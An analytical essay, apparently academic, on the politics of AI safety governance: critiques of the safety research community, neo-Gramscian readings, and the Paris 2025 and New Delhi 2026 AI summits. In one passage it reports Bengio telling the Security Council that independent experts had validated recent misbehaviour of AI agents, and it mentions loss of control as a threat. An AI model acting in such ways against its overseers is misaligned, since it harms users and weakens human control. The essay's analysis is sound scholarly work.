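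The fullest study of the experts' shared outlook is by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They examined online forums, career advice, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk built a single community through these activities, with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They conclude, in the abstract on the website of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), that the spread of the community's members through industry, universities and policy organisations ensures their continued influence on debates about AI.

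In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed described how outsiders entered the field. Some computer science professors took money from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund to free themselves from teaching for a semester. They thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it. Others told her that they disagreed with some of the ideas but liked the community. These observations about recruitment help explain why terms such as "existential risk" spread so widely, but they do not show that the terms are misleading. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the milder criticism that safety researchers escaped the faults of academia by working outside it but may have lost some of its strengths.

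Another guest in the same interview, the philosopher Émile Torres, unintentionally raises a problem for the Gramscian label. Torres argues that the profit motive explains at most half of what AI companies do, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of a movement that already believed in superintelligence. Gramsci's entrepreneur creates his own technicians and economists, but in Torres's history the intellectuals came first and some of them created the companies, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplying money later. A neo-Gramscian could answer that a rising class often wins over intellectuals who existed before it, as Gramsci recognised. That seems reasonable, although those intellectuals can also withdraw their support.

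Access may be the strongest tie between the institutes and developers, because an evaluator cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. After Bletchley, most of the developers that had promised access were slow to give it. AISI describes guidance in which France's institute treats access as a scarce resource, along with time, computing power and expertise. An institute that embarrasses a company might reasonably worry about its next request for access. To show that this worry affects an institute's work, a critic would need to find a case where one softened or delayed a result to keep its access.

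### Does the technical framing narrow the problem?

A subtler charge is that these experts help the firms by treating safety as a property of models. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made this case in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a week after the first report came out. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that the engineer Nancy Leveson helped to found, which studies accidents in systems controlled by software. In this tradition, only a whole system can be safe or unsafe, and the system includes its operators, managers and the law as well as its software.

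Dobbe objects that AI researchers confuse safety with reliability and then look for technical fixes after the important choices have been made. For example, a language model that summarises patients' notes for a hospital might pass every accuracy test, and patients might still come to harm because the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to notice missing information. Testing the model would not reveal this hazard. Dobbe also complains that the first report does not explain how the risks it covers were chosen.

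Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If he is right, governments would presumably have to approve AI systems for particular uses, which would threaten the business of selling one model for nearly everything. A purely technical idea of safety could therefore benefit the leading firms even if every test were conducted honestly. But system safety works best where an organisation is responsible for the system. When someone downloads a model to design a pathogen at home, no organisation oversees that use, so the model's own capabilities matter a great deal.

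Dobbe is fairer to the report than his title suggests. He credits it with acknowledging the limits of technical methods and mentioning system safety, though he thought the idea belonged in the executive summary. The second edition lists him as an informal reviewer and includes a section on making society more resilient to AI failures. A follower of Cox might call this trasformismo, because the editors consulted a critic while keeping general-purpose AI as their starting point. But that reading also requires Dobbe to have dropped his objection or accepted the new version, and his listing as a reviewer doesn't show that he did either.

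The narrowing may begin with what funders support. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on donors in this field, finds them unusually focused on technical rather than social questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, identify a related problem with the field's name. They argue that the simplest definition of AI safety, work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about it. That definition would also include work on bias or surveillance.

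Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the same narrowing in academic writing on existential risk. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024, found 233 publications, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81. Many of the papers compared AI with humans as if the two were rivals, and some defined dangerous AI by its consciousness. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few papers discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies.

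This is a fair criticism of those 81 papers, but they poorly represent the people who advise governments. Bareis and colleagues note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, yet they excluded such work. Much technical safety research also appears as preprints or company reports. The institutes' evaluators measure whether a model can find software flaws or help with laboratory work, and neither measurement depends on whether the model is conscious.

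Bareis and colleagues also credit the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, place him in the opposite camp, as their example of the "accelerationists" who want faster AI development, and they are clearly right. They compare his manifesto with a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence will kill everyone, and another by DAIR, an institute that studies AI's harm to marginalised communities.

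Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat AI's path as more or less fixed, which narrows the policies that seem possible. People who fear extinction favour central control by experts, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars think the harms lie so deep that reform is futile. The argument is useful because it applies to the critics too. But they examine only one text from each camp, and they show how these texts could limit policy without tracing whether they did. MIRI is also a poor example of an ally of the firms, because it wants governments to be able to halt AI development altogether and accuses the laboratories of failing to take the danger seriously.

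### Would the experts oppose the firms?

Peter Haas, the American political scientist who popularised the idea of an epistemic community in 1992, defined it by shared values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and policy aims. Ahmed and colleagues also call AI safety researchers an epistemic community, but they mean it critically. Shared beliefs and generous donors are therefore compatible with both Haas's account and the critical one. Officials who use the theory still have to decide when to defer to experts. ANU RegNet, a research school in Canberra, presents a refined version of the theory as a possible guide, but acknowledges that AI researchers disagree about the danger and that their arguments are technical.

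The two accounts predict different behavior when the experts' conclusions would be expensive for the firms. Organic intellectuals would recommend only reforms that leave the firms' position intact, whereas members of an epistemic community would also recommend reforms that weaken it if the evidence supported them.

Bengio went further than the report in his speech to the Security Council in September 2026. He asked for frontier AI to be licensed, and for its developers to carry liability insurance and show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to release. He named the concentration of power as a global threat alongside misuse and loss of control, and said that science needed "true scientific independence from the companies". Licensing alone might suit established firms, but having to prove safety before training would not, because according to Bengio they have no convincing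 technical solution.

In an earlier case, according to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety helped to draft California's SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. The center had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, so the network that Politico described was working against the companies it supposedly served. A defender of the hegemony account can point out that the bill failed, and that Bengio spoke for himself while the report he chairs makes no recommendations. On this view, the alliance can tolerate radical experts as long as its institutions stay neutral. But scientists also commonly avoid making recommendations to keep the trust of governments that disagree, and China's participation would be harder to explain if the report made them.

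Public dissent by company staff would also count against the organic-intellectual account, since they are the experts with the most to lose. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling advanced AI, resigned and complained publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. But he then joined Anthropic, another of the small group of firms that build frontier models. One resignation can't settle the question, and a better test would be whether employees who object go on to support public control of the technology or just move to another company.

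Outsiders could also check the experts' findings by repeating them. If only researchers with company ties could reproduce a dangerous result, suspicion would be justified. Bengio told the Security Council that many independent experts had validated the recent misbehaviour of AI agents. Tests for biological and chemical dangers are harder to check, because Canada's institute, which otherwise favours openness, recommends withholding the most sensitive material from publication. The reason is good, but a scientist in Brazil then has to take some of the most alarming results on trust. Outsiders can do part of this checking without a company's permission by using models that anyone can download. But repeating a result shows only that the danger is real, not why the institutes chose to study it.

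When governments change their priorities, the institutes look less independent than the experts who wrote the report. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Two months later NIST (2026) wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the consensus emerging there reflected many of the institute's own efforts. A realist would have predicted this, since the institutes are parts of governments. It also counts against the idea that the experts were leading the governments.

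## The Paris summit of 2025: the leading states abandon the safety agenda

The British and American governments began to retreat from the safety agenda at the third AI summit, which Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House. Ten months later, in December 2025, the network of safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name. More countries signed a statement in Paris, but the United States refused to. If frontier-risk governance were the project of a bloc led by the United States, the summit should have extended it to more countries under American leadership.

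### A new title and programme

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it jointly with India. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The organisers wanted wider access to AI, less environmental damage and more inclusive governance. These aims were closer to what Bletchley's critics had asked for than anything on the British agenda. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality".

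Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who went to Paris as part of the AI safety community, describes the results in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Groups hastily booked hotel rooms around the city to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks. The organisers put discussion of the new *International AI Safety Report* in a back room, and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk was science fiction.

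Paris also offers a rough test, limited to one summit, of the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The organisers had removed most of the talk of catastrophe, but investment filled the space. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted", and TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group that had a delegate there, agreed. Its *AI Action Summit* complains that the panels on human rights were few, shallow and dominated by large technology companies. Latin American governments had little influence on the agenda.

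Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said a European programme would total €200 billion, including €20 billion for "AI gigafactories". She also promised to cut red tape. Sam Altman of OpenAI, also in Paris, said Europeans did not have to regulate more.

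France was planning the summit before Trump won, as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, so his election does not explain the French programme. In late 2023, France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France itself had proposed covering such models about 18 months earlier. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister and founding member of Macron's party, warned that compliance costs could kill the company. This was ordinary lobbying for a national champion, and it was under way in the same month as the Bletchley summit.

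### The speech and the two refusals

JD Vance, the American vice-president, opened his speech by telling the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (quoted by Reuters). He had come to talk about opportunity. *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz, lists his four priorities as keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI, and making it good for workers. He attacked foreign governments for "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He did raise one kind of danger, accusing hostile foreign powers of using AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, and promised to block them (transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

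American business welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits on safety.

The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. At least 16 of the countries are southern, up from nine at Bletchley on the same strict count, and seven are African, up from three. TEDIC names further Latin American and Caribbean signatories, including Argentina and Jamaica. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 states that signed the Bletchley Declaration. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

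Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had set conditions for the text: no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published statement meets only the first condition, and the hosts, who had already dismissed existential risk as science fiction, probably needed little persuading. They held out on the other two, and the signatories promised to make AI sustainable for the planet and reaffirmed their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. They also called for "avoiding market concentration", which the Bletchley Declaration had not done. The text is vague and non-binding, but its main terms did not come from the United States.

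Some of the summit's concessions look like absorption. More than 100 civil society groups, including TEDIC, had signed a declaration calling for the AI industry to phase out fossil fuels and keep its data centres within planetary limits. The official statement offered a much weaker version of this demand, in which governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and said they had showcased "energy-friendly AI innovation". But these concessions do not meet the last part of the test for absorption, because TEDIC continued to criticise the summit.

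Britain officially gave different reasons for refusing. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found it unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. Downing Street insisted "This isn't about the US", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to say what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, was more candid about why it welcomed the decision, and its reasons included keeping opportunities to work with American partners.

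Both explanations may be true. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* quotes a spokesman saying that safety should be "baked into AI from the outset", and a government with that view could reasonably dislike the text. But Britain could also have signed and complained, as governments often do. Refusing alongside Vance had obvious diplomatic value in a week when Trump was imposing tariffs on steel.

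### The institutes and the G7

Soon after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. The change narrowed the institute's work towards severe risks, where Sunak had originally wanted the emphasis. The Americans followed some months later with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This gave a testing body a task in trade policy, since its new duties, Kraus reports, included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

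In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI for prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". They worried about the strain on power grids and the risk of being left out of the technological revolution, but did not mention biological threats or deepfake fraud. Two years earlier, the G7 had produced a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological dangers and for models that might copy themselves.

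That earlier code is good evidence for the neo-Gramscian account of the Biden years. Ben Buchanan, then Biden's adviser on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had made to the White House. Company practice had become American policy and then an allied norm, in roughly the order Cox would expect. In its AI Action Plan of mid-2025, Trump's White House attacked this norm, which the United States had largely supplied, and criticised international "codes of conduct" for promoting cultural agendas.

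Kraus also lists work that survived, including joint tests by the institutes, the *International AI Safety Report* and new laws in American states. But he regards these as increasingly the exception.

### Why this is a hard case

In Cox's account, a hegemonic institution needs at least the dominant state's support, and the United States withdrew its support for the safety programme within fifteen months of Bletchley. Neither defeat by a rival nor resistance from the South had forced it to do so. On the day the United States renounced the programme, the Paris signatories, including supposed followers such as China and India, still called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" to cooperation on safety. Such praise committed them to little, and Cox allowed that institutions can take on a life of their own, but it is hard to see whose hegemony the programme was serving.

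The Paris summit is also hard to explain under one of the rival accounts. If governments had taken up frontier risk because their experts' advice was sound, they should not have lost interest less than two weeks after those experts published their first full report, while models were improving quickly. A realist can explain the summit more easily, since the American government dropped safety when it seemed to slow American firms, and France did the same for Mistral. Britain is a partial exception because it kept paying for its institute, but a realist would also expect a middling power to stay close to its strongest ally.

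A defender of the neo-Gramscian account has three replies. They are different theories, and they predict different things.

| Reply | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The bloc kept its aims and changed its language | The same states, firms and experts keep their gains, and other governments adopt the new idea as their own | Important members lose out, or others accept the new idea only under threat |
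| The bloc is a quarrelling coalition | Washington and the technology companies fight over shares but unite against foreign regulators | One of them sides with foreign regulators against the other |
| American rule is moving from consent to coercion | Washington offers allies less and threatens them more | Allies willingly adopt American terms, with no increase in threats |

### The same aims in new words

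The new universal idea would be innovation, or prosperity. American companies kept their gains under it, and allied governments took it up at the G7. Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice after Paris also fits the Gramscian reading. He recommended that experts stop trying to win back the summits and pursue a narrower agenda of security risks, partly because this would threaten Vance's policies less. Under his plan, Britain and the United States would develop the tests and later bring in other allied nations with advanced AI. A Gramscian would see a clear example of an expert fitting his programme to what the leading state will accept. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also wanted an understanding with China, perhaps with Singapore as a go-between, and he accommodated the Americans because he thought cooperation without them would not work.

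Two studies help show whether "security" was a new language for the same thing. Both use the idea of securitisation, the process by which politicians or experts persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and so justifies exceptional measures. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguish a language of threats, which involves an enemy, from a language of risks, which calls for regulation and monitoring.

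Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells find the sharpest contrast between Biden's executive order of 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Passages about regulation made up 20.3 per cent of the coded material in the order and 3.3 per cent in the report. Passages about militarisation made up 1.6 per cent in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report, and the commission referred to China 696 times. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the difference is due to Trump and Biden, because a later Trump order used the milder language. They put more weight on which institution wrote each document, since writing about enemies is part of a national security commission's job.

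Scientists and technical groups mostly described the danger as one to humanity, while the security bodies described it as one to the nation. The vocabulary Vance used in Paris was therefore at least six years old and had developed alongside the language of Bletchley. Its victory matters for the theory because every government can join an appeal to humanity, whereas an appeal to American security leaves most of them out. Vance's phrase about a gold standard has the same defect because it openly puts American interests first, whereas Gramsci thought a leading group had to present its interests as everyone's.

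The change of language need not make policy worse for other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears biological attack and forces its own developers to limit what their models can do in biology. That makes everyone a little safer, but if the government mainly fears losing a race, it will probably spend more and take less care.

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each set of texts and scored terms by how much more often they appeared near "safety" than chance would predict. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that the two words always occur together.

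| Texts | Word most closely tied to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that word |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name: the EU a product that must not injure anyone, the US a system that must work reliably, and China a service that must not disturb social order. The European result is solid but unsurprising, because the AI Act borrows from product safety law. The American result is fragile, because "robustness" probably occurs only once in the American texts; a word used once appears in 15 overlapping windows of this length. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which by itself would associate it with stability.

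Even so, the general point helps in interpreting the signatures, because China's government could sign statements in favour of safe AI at Bletchley and in Paris without accepting a British or American idea of what that meant. Neither study traces the language from one government to another, so neither can show that Washington's vocabulary spread because others found it convincing. Kraus suspects that some leaders simply wanted to avoid another quarrel with Trump.

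The first reply therefore explains the firms' behaviour better than the governments'. It also implies that the alliance could lead as well by dismissing safety as by promoting it. If so, frontier-risk governance was never important to the alliance's power, and the claim about the summits fails even if the claim about American technology companies is right.

### Frenemies

Cecilia Rikap, an economist who studies technology monopolies, never expected the US government and the big technology companies to agree. In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), she describes them as "frenemies" in a coalition that governs much of the world economy. Each strengthens the other against outsiders while trying to take power from it at home. The government supplies contracts, electricity, and protection from foreign taxes and regulators. It also loses some independence as its departments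 increasingly rely on cloud services whose workings they cannot inspect. The companies accept costs in return. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and refunds over its Prime subscriptions, and Nvidia has to hand over 25 per cent of its sales of certain chips to China.

In Rikap's account, the coalition lasts until one side becomes strong enough to stop making concessions. The White House's AI Action Plan called for the adoption of American AI "throughout the world", and she reads the plan as part of a strategy to rebuild American hegemony.

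This account fits Paris fairly well. Vance and Altman disagreed with European regulators in nearly the same terms on the same day. The safety agenda looks like a minor concession that the coalition withdrew once it had a friendlier president. Rikap herself thinks Biden's executive order did the companies little harm, because it dealt mainly with harmful uses of AI and left model development alone. She overstates this, since the order also made developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and test results, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note.

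Her coalition differs somewhat from the bloc that the critics of Bletchley had in mind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which own the cloud infrastructure, are at its centre, while safety researchers, philanthropists and the British government hardly figure in it. On this reading, these groups were junior partners at most, and nobody in the coalition needed them enough to defend them in Paris, which would explain the hotel rooms. But a bargain between a government and three cloud companies is not enough for a historic bloc in Cox's sense, because the partners share interests without leading anyone by consent.

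Rikap's theory can also fit too many outcomes. She writes that the Commerce Department's temporary ban on foreign use of some Anthropic models in 2026 could be the government using American technology as a weapon abroad or asserting its authority over the companies. If helping the companies and punishing them both count as evidence for the coalition, only an open break could count against it. Her prediction of a united front against foreign regulators is much easier to test, and it has held so far.

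### From consent to coercion

The last reply accepts that there was a break and draws on Giovanni Arrighi, an Italian historian of capitalism who thought each leading power passed through the same cycle. It first grows by producing and trading. When profits in its main industries fall, its investors turn to finance, and this "autumn" usually ends with another power taking over. Timcke argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (tripleC, 2026) that the AI boom belongs to the American autumn. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure, while the leading developers were losing money and their valuations depended on profits that might never come.

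Timcke sees real construction mixed with speculation, doubts that China will soon succeed the United States, and expects a long period without a clear leader. He mentions America's "self-sabotage" of international institutions and alliances as one of the pressures on its position. Applying Gramsci to his argument adds the claim that a declining power relies less on consent and more on force.

The economic half of the case is already out of date. Timcke values Anthropic at $61 billion on $5 billion of revenue, but elsewhere in the same article he reports that its annual revenue had reached $47 billion by mid-2026. He also mistakenly took the cool reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign that progress might be nearing a limit. American firms may still be overvalued, but their technical lead over most of the world is hardly a sign of decline.

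The evidence of coercion is stronger. Before the summit, Vance suggested that the United States might rethink its NATO commitments if Europe cracked down on X, Elon Musk's social network. In the month of the summit, Trump signed an order setting out plans for tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules hurt American companies. In June 2026 he threatened the EU with 100 per cent tariffs over a common digital tax. The European Commission has postponed enforcement of the AI Act. Rikap attributes the delay partly to trade negotiations with Washington, but von der Leyen's own wish for simpler rules was probably another cause.

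American pressure achieved little in Paris, since the hosts kept the United Nations and the environment in the text and nearly 60 countries signed without the United States. Over the following year, threats seem to have worked better on Europe than any appeal to shared values. This makes the third reply the most accurate about relations between Washington and its allies, but it describes domination rather than hegemony. If Cox was right that American-led hegemony had ended by 1987, Bletchley was at most part of an attempt to rebuild it, and the Americans themselves abandoned that part.

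## The New Delhi summit of 2026: inclusion or absorption

The United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later it signed the declaration of the next summit, in New Delhi. The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was the first in the series hosted by a developing country. India opened the summit to the public, put development at the centre of the programme and collected far more signatures than any earlier host. Critics of the Bletchley summit had asked for much of this. A neo-Gramscian who calls the New Delhi summit absorption therefore has to show that the South gained less than it seemed to.

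### How India set the agenda

India built the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. The group on "democratizing AI resources" mattered most for the distribution of power because it dealt with computing capacity, datasets, models and skilled people. The Government of India's *Administrative Circular for the 1st Virtual Meeting of the Democratizing AI Resources* working group invited other governments to begin work in November 2025. In an attached note, Indian officials warned that concentration of these resources could leave much of the South behind. They mentioned shared computing hubs, asked how countries might pool infrastructure, and suggested treating AI resources as "shared global Public Goods". They also argued that sharing would expand the market for AI, and did not ask any company or government to give anything up.

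In *Can AI Resources Be Democratized?*, Singh and Garg (2026) describe a group of more than 30 countries whose agenda came from consultations, not from the positions of the leading AI powers. Garg chaired the group for the Indian government, so this is the organiser's own view.

Governments had nearly finished the declaration before the summit opened. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to European delegations on 10 February, and it matches the final version almost word for word. Presidents and campaigners who asked for something different in their New Delhi speeches were probably too late to change the text.

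### Ninety states and a voluntary text

The New Delhi Declaration has 92 signatories, 90 of them states, but published counts differ because governments kept joining. India announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The full list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The South Centre, a research body that developing countries run jointly, also gives a total of 92 for March 2026.

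Nearly 40 of the New Delhi signatories are southern on the strict count used for Bletchley and Paris. All the G7 countries signed, as did China and Russia, but Nigeria, South Africa and Pakistan did not. The table combines the signatures with a count of references to AI safety, which comes from *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

| Summit declaration | States | African states | United States signed | References to AI safety |
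|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | 3 | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 | 0 | Yes | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | 7 | No | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 | 12 | Yes | 0 |

The signatories acknowledge a goal under each of seven headings and then "take note of" or "recognize" some initiative, such as a charter, a platform or a set of principles. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a short text. The signatories do not mention computing power or data by name, although these were the main subjects of India's note in November. They also leave out human rights, the United Nations and market concentration, all of which the Paris signatories had addressed.

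These omissions help explain why the United States signed. Washington had reportedly wanted a Paris text that left out existential risk, the environment and the UN. It nearly got such a text in New Delhi, where the signatories addressed the environment only in terms of energy efficiency and AI's growing demand for natural resources. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the United States may be open to voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules. The thin text also has a simple diplomatic explanation, which is that a host seeking as many signatories as possible will drop whatever an important government dislikes. Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules* quotes India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, saying on the eve of the announcement that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of countries.

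Discussion of frontier risk continued mainly outside the official text. A working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, but the signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons". Yoshua Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

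The 90 signatures are therefore not evidence that the South consented to frontier-risk governance, because the text the governments signed did not include it. If the summit absorbed any countries, it brought them into a wider order built on American technology.

### Passive revolution and trasformismo

A neo-Gramscian would call the New Delhi summit a passive revolution achieved through trasformismo, the absorption of southern ideas and politicians. Southern governments had demanded access, recognition and development. They received a declaration that used their vocabulary, and a southern prime minister took the stage with the heads of the leading AI firms, but the same few companies still owned the best models and most of the chips.

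The published assessments of the summit do not use these terms, so this reading applies the theory to the case. The AI Now Institute came closest a month before the summit, when it expected democratisation, climate and development to appear in a "defanged form" that would maintain dependence on existing powers.

The best evidence for absorption is an American speech. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), speaking for the White House, said that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents" and isolates developing countries, complaints that critics of the leading firms had been making for years. He then defined AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and warned countries against trying to rebuild the whole "AI stack", from chips to applications, by themselves. Four American agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing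 countries pay for American imports. Volunteers would help them use what they bought, and local companies could join the American export packages.

Many people who call for sovereignty want to depend less on American companies, but Kratsios presented sovereignty as a reason to buy from them. This closely resembles what happened to self-reliance in Cox's example. It is also closer to hegemony than JD Vance's speech in Paris, because the United States was now offering weaker states something they wanted.

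Brazil fits the theory less well. Dias (2026) reports in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* that President Lula went to New Delhi to argue for multilateral rules. In 2025, under Brazil's presidency, the BRICS countries had called for the UN to lead in writing them. The Declaration does not mention the UN, but Lula signed it, reportedly with reluctance. He also met Google's chief executive and discussed investment in data centres, which looks like co-optation. Yet he told the same summit that when a few control algorithms and infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". Absorption would have meant adapting Brazil's demand into something harmless, whereas the negotiators left it out and Lula continued to make it.

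### Did resources, decisions or obligations move?

Three checks can help to distinguish absorption from a real gain. The first is whether a southern country obtained computing power, data or money it could use without a foreign owner's permission. The second is whether southern governments gained a vote or veto over something that the leading firms or states now decide. The third is whether firms became obliged to do something burdensome, with a penalty for refusing.

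India did well on resources, if the promises hold. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. Nolan reports that two Indian conglomerates made the largest pledges, with Reliance promising $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Much of that money would therefore arrive after Vaishnaw's two-year period. India also set a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, for its national capacity by the end of 2026.

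Senegal and Bolivia got much less. For countries like these, the summit produced a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which 25 countries and organisations endorsed, and MAITRI, a platform meant to connect governments and researchers with computing power, data and models. Garg said in May that the real work was only beginning. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called at the summit for a $3 billion fund for AI in developing countries. Kratsios told the same audience that America's four largest AI companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than 200 times the size of the proposed fund.

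A data centre in India is also not necessarily under Indian control. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital needed access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". The environmental effects, however, are local. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres will use 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Developers can build them without a comprehensive environmental assessment.

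India chose the themes and ran the working groups, which gave it real power over the agenda, but only for one summit. Switzerland will host the next one. Southern governments gained no say over the release of frontier models or the export of advanced chips. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the supply of semiconductors, but other southern states gained nothing from that.

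Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to test models better in neglected languages and cultures. Better testing could help users, because a model that is reliable in English may give bad medical advice in Bhojpuri. But better performance in Indian languages also brings the companies more customers. The South Centre notes that the companies are to report progress through the G7's Hiroshima process, which is itself voluntary. Nothing in the commitments would stop a company from releasing a product, whereas in Seoul companies had promised not to release a model that they could not make safe enough.

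India therefore gained resources, no southern government gained a lasting say over frontier AI, and the firms accepted almost no burden.

### Who thinks the South gained

The South Centre gives the most favourable assessment, arguing that India showed the needs of developing countries can be central to the global AI agenda and that UN bodies should now build on the result. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, Research ICT Africa also welcomes the broader agenda and membership, but calls the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition. The Paris summit had done better, producing a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI and $400 million for public-interest AI. France, a rich northern host, thus arguably passed the resources check more clearly than India did.

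Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) focus on companies and civil society in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, written for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights group that includes technology companies, and the Centre for Communication Governance at a Delhi university. They credit India with giving researchers and campaigners more space than earlier hosts did. But they write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", and civil society could not attend on the day Modi spoke to heads of state and executives. The summit series also has no secretariat and no system for tracking promises between summits.

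In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings commentary, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) go further and describe corporate capture. They argue that sovereignty becomes "a marketing opportunity" when governments build essential services on closed systems they cannot audit. Kratsios's speech supports this argument. They also complain that the summit clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, but this is weaker evidence because an awkward date may not reflect anyone's interests.

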